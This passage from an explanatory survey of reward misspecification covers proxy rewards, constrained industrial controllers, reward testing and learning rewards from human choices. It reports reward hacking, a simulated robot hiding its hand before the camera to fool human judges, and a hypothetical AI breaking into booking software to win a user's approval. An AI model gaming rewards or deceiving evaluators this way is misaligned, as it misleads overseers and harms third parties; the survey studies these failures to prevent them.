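Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with 30,400 combinations of settings and proxies. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Early stopping with the correct angle prevented every such fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. The 19.3% isn't an estimate for real projects, because the proxies were random blends of two reward functions and nobody had chosen them to be sensible. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle either from the data behind a learned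 reward or from expert judgements of the true reward, which requires experts who can judge it.

### Correlated under ordinary driving

Laidlaw and colleagues start from how people choose proxies. A traffic engineer picks average speed because, on the roads she knows, faster traffic goes with shorter commutes. So they define a proxy relative to a reference policy, which they call the base policy. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

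The first condition excludes rewards that were never plausible proxies, such as the true reward with a minus sign. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking. When the reference is a standard model of human driving, average speed and commute time are clearly correlated in the expected direction, and blocking the ramp is clearly hacking. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation when they measured the same kind of proxy over whole runs of their own learners. The two results are compatible because they describe different driving, and average speed is a good measure of traffic when nobody parks on the ramp.

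The remedy is to charge the learner for straying from the reference policy. It maximises

J(π, proxy) − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how much time the two policies spend in each state and action. It grows quickly when the new policy does something that the reference policy almost never does.

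Suppose human drivers spend 0.1% of their time stopped on the ramp and the learner's cars spend 10%. With only two possibilities, "stopped" and "not stopped", χ² is 0.1²/0.001 + 0.9²/0.999 − 1 = 9.8, and its square root is 3.1. If human drivers were stopped only 0.001% of the time, the square root would be 31.6. The KL divergence, a common alternative in language model training, would rise only from 0.37 to 0.83.

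It also matters that the penalty compares the states each policy visits and not just the actions it takes. A glucose controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes almost the same actions, but the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range.

The table gives the median true reward that Laidlaw and colleagues report over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The tomato world is a small grid in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

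| Training | Traffic | Epidemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

In the traffic task, the controller performs disastrously without the χ² penalty. With it, the controller beats human driving and closes 84% of the gap to training on the true reward. In the epidemic task, the penalty closes only 11% of the gap. The penalty is more reliable at preventing reward hacking than at producing good performance.

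Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that if the proxy gain, in units of σ, exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ², the true reward is higher than under the reference policy. This condition is very hard to meet with a weak proxy, because the gain can never exceed √χ², and at r = 0.3 it has to reach 95% of that maximum, compared with 44% at r = 0.9. The guarantee also covers only policies that do things the reference policy sometimes does. The scores in the table come from the penalty strength that did best on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not have known.

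### Preparing for the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the reference policy and the correlation but change what the learner maximises. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy, find the one under which the current policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. The search has an exact solution. If g is the proxy gain over the reference policy in standard deviations, the worst-case gain is

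r·g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

A little algebra shows that this becomes positive at exactly the point where Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee does, so the new formula can't certify any policy that the old one couldn't. But it gives the exact worst case, while the old formula gives only a lower limit on it, so training has a more accurate target.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the four tasks above and on a language model. They report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method and describe the true rewards as "competitive". The worst-case result is partly to be expected, since the method optimises for it. In a fairer test, they fixed the trained policies for the traffic and epidemic tasks and scored them on 1,000 randomly drawn reward functions at each of several correlation levels. The new method had the highest average and the smallest spread across a wide range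 of levels, but the methods' averages moved closer together as the correlation fell.

They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. It uses a second neural network to estimate how unusual each state is under the reference policy, and the original version trained this network too little, so the learner still reached states the reference policy hardly ever visits. Training the network more thoroughly reduced this considerably.

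The designer still has to supply r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which gave r = 0.3 for traffic and r = 0.9 for glucose. This avoids using the true reward, but each value of r defines a different set of possible rewards, so the worst cases aren't directly comparable, a difficulty they acknowledge.

A variant narrows the possibilities by assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. It did better than the general method when the evaluation used the same features, but its performance declined when the evaluation included new ones. In the traffic task, the proxy omits commute time, and a designer who had thought to list that feature would have nearly fixed the reward already. Having to think of every relevant feature is the same difficulty as having to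 list every vase in a room.

### Discounting rewards that are in doubt

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and has several people rate it. The method gives the reward less weight wherever the networks or the raters disagree, and doesn't use a reference policy. Singha compared it with nine other algorithms in small grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. The method also kept safety violations near zero when random noise of 10% to 30% affected the ratings. However, the experiments used three simulated raters, and the paper is a single-author preprint, so the 93.6% figure needs independent confirmation.

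The method assumes that the reward is most wrong where the uncertainty is greatest. That's plausible for a learned reward in unfamiliar situations, but not for the blocked ramp. Average speed with the ramp blocked is easy to measure, and after enough practice all the networks would agree on its value. Human raters could add uncertainty, but only if they judged the traffic rather than the average speed and disagreed with each other.

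### Where a reference policy comes from

For traffic, the reference policy is easy to get because millions of people already drive. Drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp and stay there, so a penalty for departing from their behaviour discourages the learner from doing it, even though no one wrote this into the reward. A learner without language can receive part of what people want in this way.

Penalizing departures from a reference policy works only where somebody already does the task acceptably. A designer with a new kind of plant may have no record of acceptable operation, and if the record shows bad operation, any policy that beats it counts as free of hacking. The learner also picks up unwanted habits from the reference policy. If drivers routinely speed past a school and the proxy leaves the school out, the penalty gives the learner no reason to slow down. The penalty also discourages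 useful departures, such as self-driving cars travelling safely in tighter groups than human drivers could manage.

The average true reward also doesn't protect every driver. If a controller saves each of 2,000 drivers ten seconds but holds one car on the ramp for an hour, the average commute still improves, so this wouldn't count as hacking under any definition based on that average. The highway authority could prevent this by forbidding the controller to hold any car for more than a minute, much as engineers at industrial plants limit what their controllers may do.

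## The cooling plant: a working industrial controller

One of the best-documented cases of a reinforcement learner running real machinery relied heavily on limits on the controller. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane put a learner in charge of the cooling at two sites. The learner cut the energy used for cooling by about 9% at a university campus and 13% at a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

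The learner's reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. With that reward alone, the learner would have scored highest by switching everything off. A list of 83 limits prevented this, and most of the difficulty of specifying the objective was in writing that list.

### What the learner saw and did

A chiller plant cools water, which pumps send around a building to cool its air. The water comes back warm. Chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, move its heat into a second loop of water, and cooling towers outside release that heat into the air. Normally a fixed set of rules determines which machines run and how hard.

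Every five minutes the learner received 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on. It could adjust 12 settings, including the water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F, or about 4 to 11°C), the flow through the pumps, and the number of cooling towers in use.

The program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respected every limit on the settings themselves. Ten neural networks then predicted how much energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each restricted sensor would reach. The program discarded any combination whose predicted sensor value came within one standard deviation of a limit, using the standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions. For example, if the water had to stay at or below 45°F, the program would discard a combination with a prediction of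 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F, however much energy it would save. From the remaining combinations, the program usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar allowance for the spread of the predictions. About one time in twenty, it tried a promising but uncertain combination to learn more. If no combination was left, the old rules took over.

Comparing two controllers in a real building is difficult because the weather changes, so Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learner and the old rules for three months at each site. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The old rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites. But both trials ran between the cool and warm seasons, and the learner saved less when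 the weather was hot and demand was high, so the savings might be smaller over a whole summer. The companies also analysed their own trials. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accurately describes the evidence as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

Some of the savings came from a trade-off that the old rules handled crudely. The learner often ran the cooling towers harder to get colder water in the second loop, which used more energy at the towers but saved an even larger amount at the chillers.

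### Google's data centres

The algorithm grew out of a controller for Google's own data centres. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control*, explain that Google began with a system that only made recommendations. Operators found these useful but tiring to carry out by hand, so the next version controlled the cooling directly. Operators wrote its safety limits, the local control system checked each instruction again, and operators could take back control at any time. Google reports that the improvement in efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months, even though Google had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range. The economics survey doesn't count this as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the published account doesn't make clear whether the controller used reinforcement learning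 or a form of predictive control.

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate Google project in which a learner controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. The learner varied these at random within a safe range for three hours, fitted a simple model of the results and used it to plan. Its objective was a weighted sum of squared terms for missing the target temperatures and pressures and for using the fans and valves. When both the learner and the existing controllers were close to their targets, the learner's fan and valve terms, a proxy for dollar cost, were 18% lower, three times the actual saving of 6%. A version that controlled the air temperature at the servers directly saved about 9% in dollars, though each comparison rests on only a day or so of operation by the learner.

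Both projects had trouble learning from records of existing practice. Lazic and colleagues found that a model trained on a week of historical records controlled the floor at higher cost than one trained on three hours of random exploration. The old controllers had varied their settings so little that the records contained hardly any information about the settings' effects. Luo and colleagues eventually discarded the data from the old rules for the same reason, although they had about ten times as much of it. A record of acceptable operation may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if the system were run differently.

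### A ceiling and a price

In a constrained objective, the learner looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, C is the expected total of some cost and d is the ceiling on it. With a weighted penalty, it instead maximises J(π) − λC(π), where λ is the price of a unit of cost. Luo and colleagues put their ceilings on individual readings instead of an expected total, for example by requiring the highest water temperature in the next 15 minutes to be at most 45°F.

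The difference is clearest when conditions change. Suppose a plant has three plans for the day, and the owner will accept at most 10 minutes of uncomfortable warmth. On a hot day, every plan uses three times as much energy.

| Plan | Warm minutes | Mild day: energy | Mild day: energy plus penalty (λ = 0.5) | Hot day: energy | Hot day: energy plus penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooling | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
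| Slight saving | 10 | 90 | 95 | 270 | 275 |
| Large saving | 60 | 70 | 100 | 210 | 240 |

A ceiling of 10 minutes selects the slight saving on both days. A penalty of 0.5 per warm minute selects it on the mild day, but selects an hour of discomfort on the hot day because there is more energy to save. To select the slight saving, the penalty λ must be between 0.4 and 1 on the mild day and between 1.2 and 3 on the hot day, so no single value works for both. The penalty for breaking the robot's vase had the same weakness, since a long enough detour made breaking it worthwhile.

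People also find it easier to state a limit than a penalty. A facility manager knows that the water shouldn't go above 45°F, but has probably never considered how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth. Luo and colleagues say they found it very hard to get specific penalty values from anyone. There is some evidence that enforcing limits directly also works better. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a system that imitated existing control and then corrected unsafe actions had far fewer thermal violations than one that relied on reward shaping, and still saved substantial power.

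A ceiling also has drawbacks. The learner gains nothing by staying well below the limit, so if it can save energy by letting the water warm up, it will run right up to 45°F. And the ceiling is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the learner would obey the limits on settings, but not the limits on future temperatures, which depend on the weather and on what people in the building do. The learner stayed within the temperature limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

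### Getting the limits out of people's heads

The 83 limits, 59 on settings and 24 on sensor readings, came from earlier experience and from many conversations with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could immediately tell whether something was wrong in a given situation, but they had never had to list every possible problem in advance, let alone write the list as inequalities. Some of their rules were simple, such as not turning a chiller on and off more than once every two hours. But one temperature limit was calculated from nested minimums and maximums of six other quantities, some of which the managers changed from time to time.

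The first list contained mistakes. Luo and colleagues describe limits that were too strict, but no requirements that were missing. Sometimes two or more limits conflicted, leaving no allowed combination of settings. At other times the engineers compared the learner's choices with those of the old rules and found that the list forbade sensible things the old rules did. They then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

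That doesn't show that the list was complete. Engineers can detect an overly strict limit from the control system, because the program finds no valid action or passes up an obvious saving, but when a limit is missing the program runs smoothly and the energy figures may even improve. If nobody had thought of noise, for example, running the cooling towers harder could keep people in the apartments awake, and the engineers would find out only if someone complained and someone else connected the complaint with the new controller. Luo and colleagues report no such problem. Either side could switch the learner off whenever its choices made them uneasy, which uses the managers' skill at judging particular situations, but only for problems they can see.

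A limit may also constrain the wrong quantity. At one point, the thermometer in a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the main supply pipe, and the 45°F limit applied to the pipe. The learner set the chiller to 47°F, so the pipe's thermometer read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as the learner correcting for a faulty sensor. That's right if the pipe's thermometer was the accurate one. If it was reading low, the water was too warm and only the reading met the limit. A limit on a reading is also a proxy for a limit on the actual temperature, and a learner that benefits from operating at the limit will benefit from any error in its favour.

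Constraints work well for harms that people have thought of, that sensors can detect, and that appear within the period the learner predicts. Slow harms are difficult to handle even when everyone knows about them. The model looked only 15 minutes ahead, so it couldn't predict whether one fewer chiller would be enough for the next two hours, and the engineers wrote a separate rule for the number of chillers. They also kept the order in which the chillers take turns out of the learner's control, because balancing their wear would have required predicting weeks ahead. The learner's objective didn't include a general side-effect penalty, which is meant to cover harms that nobody has listed.

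### A factory heating network in 2026

More recent deployments have had mixed results. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its reinforcement learning agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Cook (2025) reports that use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, fell by 10–15%, and power use fell by about 5%. These are the companies' own figures, and a detailed evaluation was still under way, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.

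Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, report fuller and less favourable measurements. Their learner ran a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt, with a boiler, two units that produce both heat and electricity, and a heat store. The reward was a weighted sum of financial costs and penalties for falling short of the target temperature, switching machines on and running them too briefly. Low temperatures and machine wear have no market price, so the team set the penalty weights by reference to the existing rule-based controller. The team also set hard limits in addition to the reward. The learner couldn't stop a heat-and-power unit within three hours of starting it, and the old rules took over if the network's temperature left a safe range.

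| | Rules, simulation (90 days) | Learner, simulation (90 days) | Rules, real plant (3 days) | Learner, real plant (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, euro cents per kWh | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature, °C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

The learner did better than the rule-based controller on cost, temperature and reward in simulation, but worse on all three in the real plant. It did badly by its own reward too, so this isn't reward hacking. The simulator didn't match the plant closely enough, even after the team had calibrated it with real data. Three days is a short test, and the two controllers started from different conditions, but the gap in temperature is large. The reward may also have contributed. The learner constantly charged and discharged the heat store and didn't take advantage of the hours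 when electricity was cheap. Lademann and colleagues suspect that the reward weights, the discount factor and the lack of price and demand forecasts caused this.

The controller can therefore perform poorly even when the reward is correct, and a poor result doesn't show which part of the system is at fault. This is a reason to test the reward separately before training on it.

### Testing a reward before using it

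The simplest test needs no learner. A designer takes two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, adds up the reward for each, and checks that the better outcome scores higher. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes applying this test with colleagues in 2023 to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked, which everyone would prefer, with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the comparison, seven gave the car that crashes a higher total reward.

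The trade-off is usually easy to see once someone does the arithmetic. One of the seven gives up to 1 for each step at high speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so a little over ten fast steps outweigh a crash.

A second test measures how high the risk of a crash can be before driving scores worse than staying parked. If arriving earns 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50, the two options have the same expected reward when the chance of a crash is one in six. On trips of 10 km, that is an average of one crash every 60 km. Rewards that pass the first test can still do badly on this one. One of them gives 1 for getting through an intersection and −10 for a collision. Ignoring a small time penalty, it favors crossing over waiting as long as fewer than one in 11 crossings end in a crash. Making the crash penalty enormous can also fail, because some learning algorithms clip every reward to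 between −1 and 1. A penalty of −1,000,000 for crashing would then shrink to −1, the same size as a reward of +1 for arriving.

Few designers seem to work this way. Of 24 reinforcement learning experts in a survey that Knox reports, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training a learner, looking at its behaviour and adjusting the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that this process tends to fit the reward to one learning algorithm and its settings. They asked experts to write rewards for a simulated creature that has to manage its hunger and thirst on a small grid, with food and water in different places. Of the participants, 68% overfitted their rewards in this way. One tried a reward that scored 138,092 on average with a standard algorithm called DDQN, then settled on another that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. Also,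 53% wrote rewards whose best possible policy did badly when the food and water were far apart, a fault that no learning algorithm could have fixed.

Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the creature's conditions from best to worst and given each a number. One expert gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. This method doesn't account for how rewards add up over time. A creature that stays beside the water can collect 0.3 at nearly every step, so fetching food may never be worthwhile if the food is far enough away.

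The cooling engineers also adjusted their limits until the learner behaved as they expected. They had little choice, because they had only one real plant and no accurate simulator. But the final limits were fitted to that learner, and a stronger one could find gaps in them that it never reached.

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) turn the comparison of outcomes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of outcomes, which may include gambles, and the coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking agrees with the person's. It is based on Kendall's tau, which in its simplest form is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means complete reversal.

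Suppose a person ranks four outcomes from best to worst: arriving, staying parked, a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, and a certain crash. These outcomes make six pairs.

| Reward | Arrive | Stay parked | Gamble | Crash | Pairs in the wrong order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly for distance covered | 8 | 0 | 7.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Crash penalty of 50 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −50 | 1 | 0.67 |
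| Crash penalty of 1,000 | 10 | 0 | −91 | −1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Computing the score only takes someone who can rank some outcomes, not someone who knows the true reward. But the score counts disagreements without weighing how serious they are, so a reward under which a crash on every tenth trip is acceptable still gets a respectable 0.67. Even the perfect score depends on which outcomes are on the list. The last reward still ranks driving above parking when one trip in 200 ends in a crash, and the person ranking the outcomes never saw that gamble. She could have judged it immediately, just as the facility managers could judge any situation they were shown.

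## The simulated robot: learning the objective from people's choices

In reward learning, a program estimates the reward from people's choices, so nobody has to write it by hand. People make these choices by judging the learner's behaviour or by doing the task themselves.

In the best-known example, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Almost anyone can recognise a backflip, but few people could define one in terms of joint angles and speeds, and nobody can demonstrate one with a body like Hopper's.

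### From choices to a reward

Three processes run at the same time:

1. The robot moves, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward that a neural network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. For each pair she picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that she can't tell.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices people have made so far.

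The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the rule is:

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the sums are 2 and 1, the person should pick the first clip 73% of the time; if they are 4 and 1, 95% of the time. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other. When the person picks the clip that the model rated lower, training raises the predicted reward for what happens in that clip and lowers it for what happens in the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is random, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the better clip is obvious.

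The backflip took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a factor that depended on height and some other quantities. This reward produced a backflip, but they thought it looked much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons. They were judging their own method, and had supplied the backflip comparisons themselves.

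Tasks with a known reward allow a stricter test. On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner trained on 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the learner trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the game's score with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing, the learner trained on human comparisons never got past the first level.

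Most of the people judging the learner in these experiments were given the task in words, which the learner never receives. Contractors read a short description of each task before they started. For Hopper's ordinary walking task, they read that the robot's centre should move to the right and that height breaks ties. So people can convey an aim they hold in words to a non-linguistic learner by turning it into several hundred choices, though the learner misses whatever those choices don't convey.

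### The hand in front of the camera

The reward model predicts what a person would choose after watching a clip, and that choice is only a proxy for what people want. OpenAI reports that a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the camera and the object. The robot only appeared to be holding the object, but the people watching approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

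More comparisons from the same camera angle would only have strengthened the reward for holding the hand in front of the object. To fix the problem, someone had to notice the trick and change what the judges could see.

In Pong, by contrast, more feedback does help. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe a learner that stopped receiving feedback early in training. As it continued to explore, it reached situations that nobody had judged, and the reward model overestimated the reward for some of them. The learner settled on hitting the ball back and forth without winning or losing a point. Christiano and colleagues saw similar endless rallies when they collected all their comparisons at the start. If people are still watching, they can mark such behaviour down as soon as it appears.

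The method therefore needs people for as long as the learner's behaviour keeps changing. They review only about 0.1% of that behaviour, but this can still mean several thousand pairs of clips. They must also be able to tell from a clip whether things are going well, which gets harder when the important part is out of view. Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gives a hypothetical case in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an AI system for a table at a full restaurant. The system breaks into the booking software and replaces somebody else's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives it a thumbs up.

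### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

People can also show what they want by doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The reward can help a learner outperform the person or work in a new place. A learner that only copied the behaviour could hardly do better than the person, and it might fail in a new place.

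Demonstrations and comparisons also work well together. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained a learner to imitate recorded human play and then to improve on it using comparisons. Demonstrations require someone who can already play, but they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In two games that require a lot of exploration, the learner made no progress with comparisons alone.

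Inferring a reward from behaviour is hard because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, like the rescaling of the pump's rewards, and some can be resolved with more observation. For example, if a driver has only one road home, her route doesn't show which roads she likes, but an observer could learn more by watching her in towns that have several.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify an ambiguity that no amount of watching removes. It arises because people make mistakes. Suppose a man drives home along the coast every evening, although the motorway is ten minutes quicker. Each of these accounts predicts exactly what he does:

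| What he wants | How he chooses | What a car that served this aim would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sea views | Well | Take the coast road |
| To get home soon | He wrongly thinks the coast road is quicker | Take the motorway |
| To get home as late as possible | He makes the same mistake, and picks whatever he thinks serves his aim worst | Drive around all night |
| Nothing at all | He takes the coast road whatever he wants | Anything |

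Armstrong and Mindermann call the middle column a planner, p, which turns a reward R into a policy, p(R). The observer sees only the policy. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment perfectly, so further watching would teach it nothing. Even then, any reward can be paired with a planner that produces that policy. They also use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, under some reward that fits the behaviour it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as it ever could.

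Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By that measure, the second and third accounts are about equally simple, because turning one into the other only takes two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The last account needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every account has to contain in some form, so no other account can be much simpler.

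A realistic account is probably longer, because it must state how strong each of a person's biases is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A true account of those people's preferences would have to include that difference. Simplicity would then favour an empty account over the true one. This last step is a conjecture that they argue for but do not prove. The other results hold for any programming language that can express operations like "reverse the reward" briefly, as ordinary languages can.

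People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, such as that a man who drives home probably wants to arrive. They call these normative assumptions. So the result shows only that somebody has to supply some assumptions about how people choose, not that a machine can't learn what people want. LaCroix uses the same ambiguity in his argument that alignment requires language.

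The formula for comparing clips relies on an assumption of this kind, that a judge usually picks the clip with more reward and makes mistakes only at random. The people who watched the robot's hand all made the same mistake, and the formula can't account for that.

### Means mistaken for ends

Judges can also break the assumption without making a mistake. A person may prefer a clip of a robot halfway up a ladder because of what they expect to come next, though nothing good has happened yet. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when a program treats such choices as judgments of the clip alone.

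The environment has three states and could describe a robot that delivers parcels. While the robot waits, there is a 1% chance each minute that a parcel arrives. The robot then has to pick it up, which gives a reward of −1 because of wear. A minute later, it can hand the parcel over for a reward of 100 and go back to waiting, or keep holding it for a reward of −1 a minute.

A full round takes 102 minutes on average and earns 99, so delivering every parcel earns 0.97 a minute. This agrees with Marklund and colleagues' general formula for the best average reward, ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), where ε is the chance of a parcel and M is the reward for delivering it. Holding one parcel for ever earns −1 a minute, the worst possible result.

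Now suppose people compare single steps from the same starting point, and prefer whichever leaves the robot with better prospects. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough such comparisons, the standard method gives each state a reward equal to its value, meaning everything that can be expected to follow from it. Setting waiting to zero, the numbers for the parcel robot are:

| State | True reward | Learned reward |
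|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| Holding a parcel | −1 | 97 |
| Handing it over | 100 | 99 |

The people were right that a robot holding a parcel is in nearly as good a position as one handing it over. But the robot can collect a reward of 97 every minute by keeping the parcel, and only about 1.9 a minute by delivering it and waiting for the next, so it never delivers anything.

If the learned reward were 98% true reward and only 2% value, holding the parcel would be about as good as delivering it, and with any more value in the mixture the robot would keep it. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that any share of value, however small, leads to the worst result if the final reward is large enough and chances to earn it are rare enough.

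Rewarding progress did no harm in the earlier shaping result because potential-based shaping rewards a change in value. With that kind of shaping, the robot would earn a bonus when it picked the parcel up and roughly nothing for continuing to hold it. Under the learned reward, the robot earns the value itself repeatedly while it holds the parcel.

The environment is vulnerable because the learner can reach the real goal only rarely and can stay indefinitely at a step along the way. Marklund and colleagues see the same pattern in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where one of Ibarz and colleagues' learners had to cross a ladder to reach a key. It stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high.

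That case supports the theorem less directly than it seems to. In most of their experiments, Ibarz and colleagues used a program instead of human judges, and it compared clips by the game's actual score without looking ahead. Christiano and colleagues had also noticed that learned rewards sometimes favored whatever usually comes before an actual reward, even when a program was the judge. This may happen because a clip that contains a success usually also contains the lead-up to it, and the comparison doesn't show which moment made the clip better. Ibarz and colleagues also found that exploits of a learned reward persisted only after they had stopped updating it.

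The theorem concerns one small environment, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general version to future work. The theorem also depends on how people choose. Marklund and colleagues mention work by Knox and colleagues on judges who rate each action by how close it comes to the best one available. If a program wrongly treats those ratings as rewards, the best policy stays the same, but learners still did badly in experiments where the ratings were only approximate.

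Instructions could help. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which is roughly what the formula assumes. But for a four-legged robot, they also asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Standing is a means of moving, and rewarding it made the robot learn faster. Rewarding a means to the goal can therefore help in one environment and ruin the result in another, so the designer has to know which kind of environment she has.

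### A written reward as evidence

Designers still write rewards by hand, and even a wrong reward contains information. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, just as inverse reinforcement learning treats behaviour.

A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where it can. She tests her reward on a practice map with grass, dirt paths and a target. The robot later works on a map that also has lava. Alice never thought about lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that optimises the reward literally may drive into it.

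Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the practice map:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour on the practice map)

Here β stands for how good Alice is at designing rewards. Suppose β is 1 and she had two rewards to choose from, one that sends the robot along the path and one that sends it across the lawn. These routes are worth 10 and 6 to her if she cares about the grass, and 6 and 10 if she doesn't. She would write the reward for the path 98% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, a robot given the reward for the path can infer with 98% probability that she cares about the grass.

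The same reasoning gives no information about lava. The practice map has no lava, so each route on it has the same value to Alice whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't mind it. All three possibilities therefore stay as likely as they were, and the robot ends up confident only about what Alice tested.

Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot earns 20 for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses lava, and the long route takes 8 steps around it. The lava is equally likely to be worth −50, 0 or 50.

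| Value of the lava | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −34 | 12 |
| 0 | 16 | 12 |
| 50 | 66 | 12 |
| Average | 16 | 12 |
| Worst case | −34 | 12 |

A robot that maximises the average of the rewards it considers plausible takes the short route, as it would if it were certain of its reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among those rewards, so it goes around the lava without having to be told that lava is dangerous.

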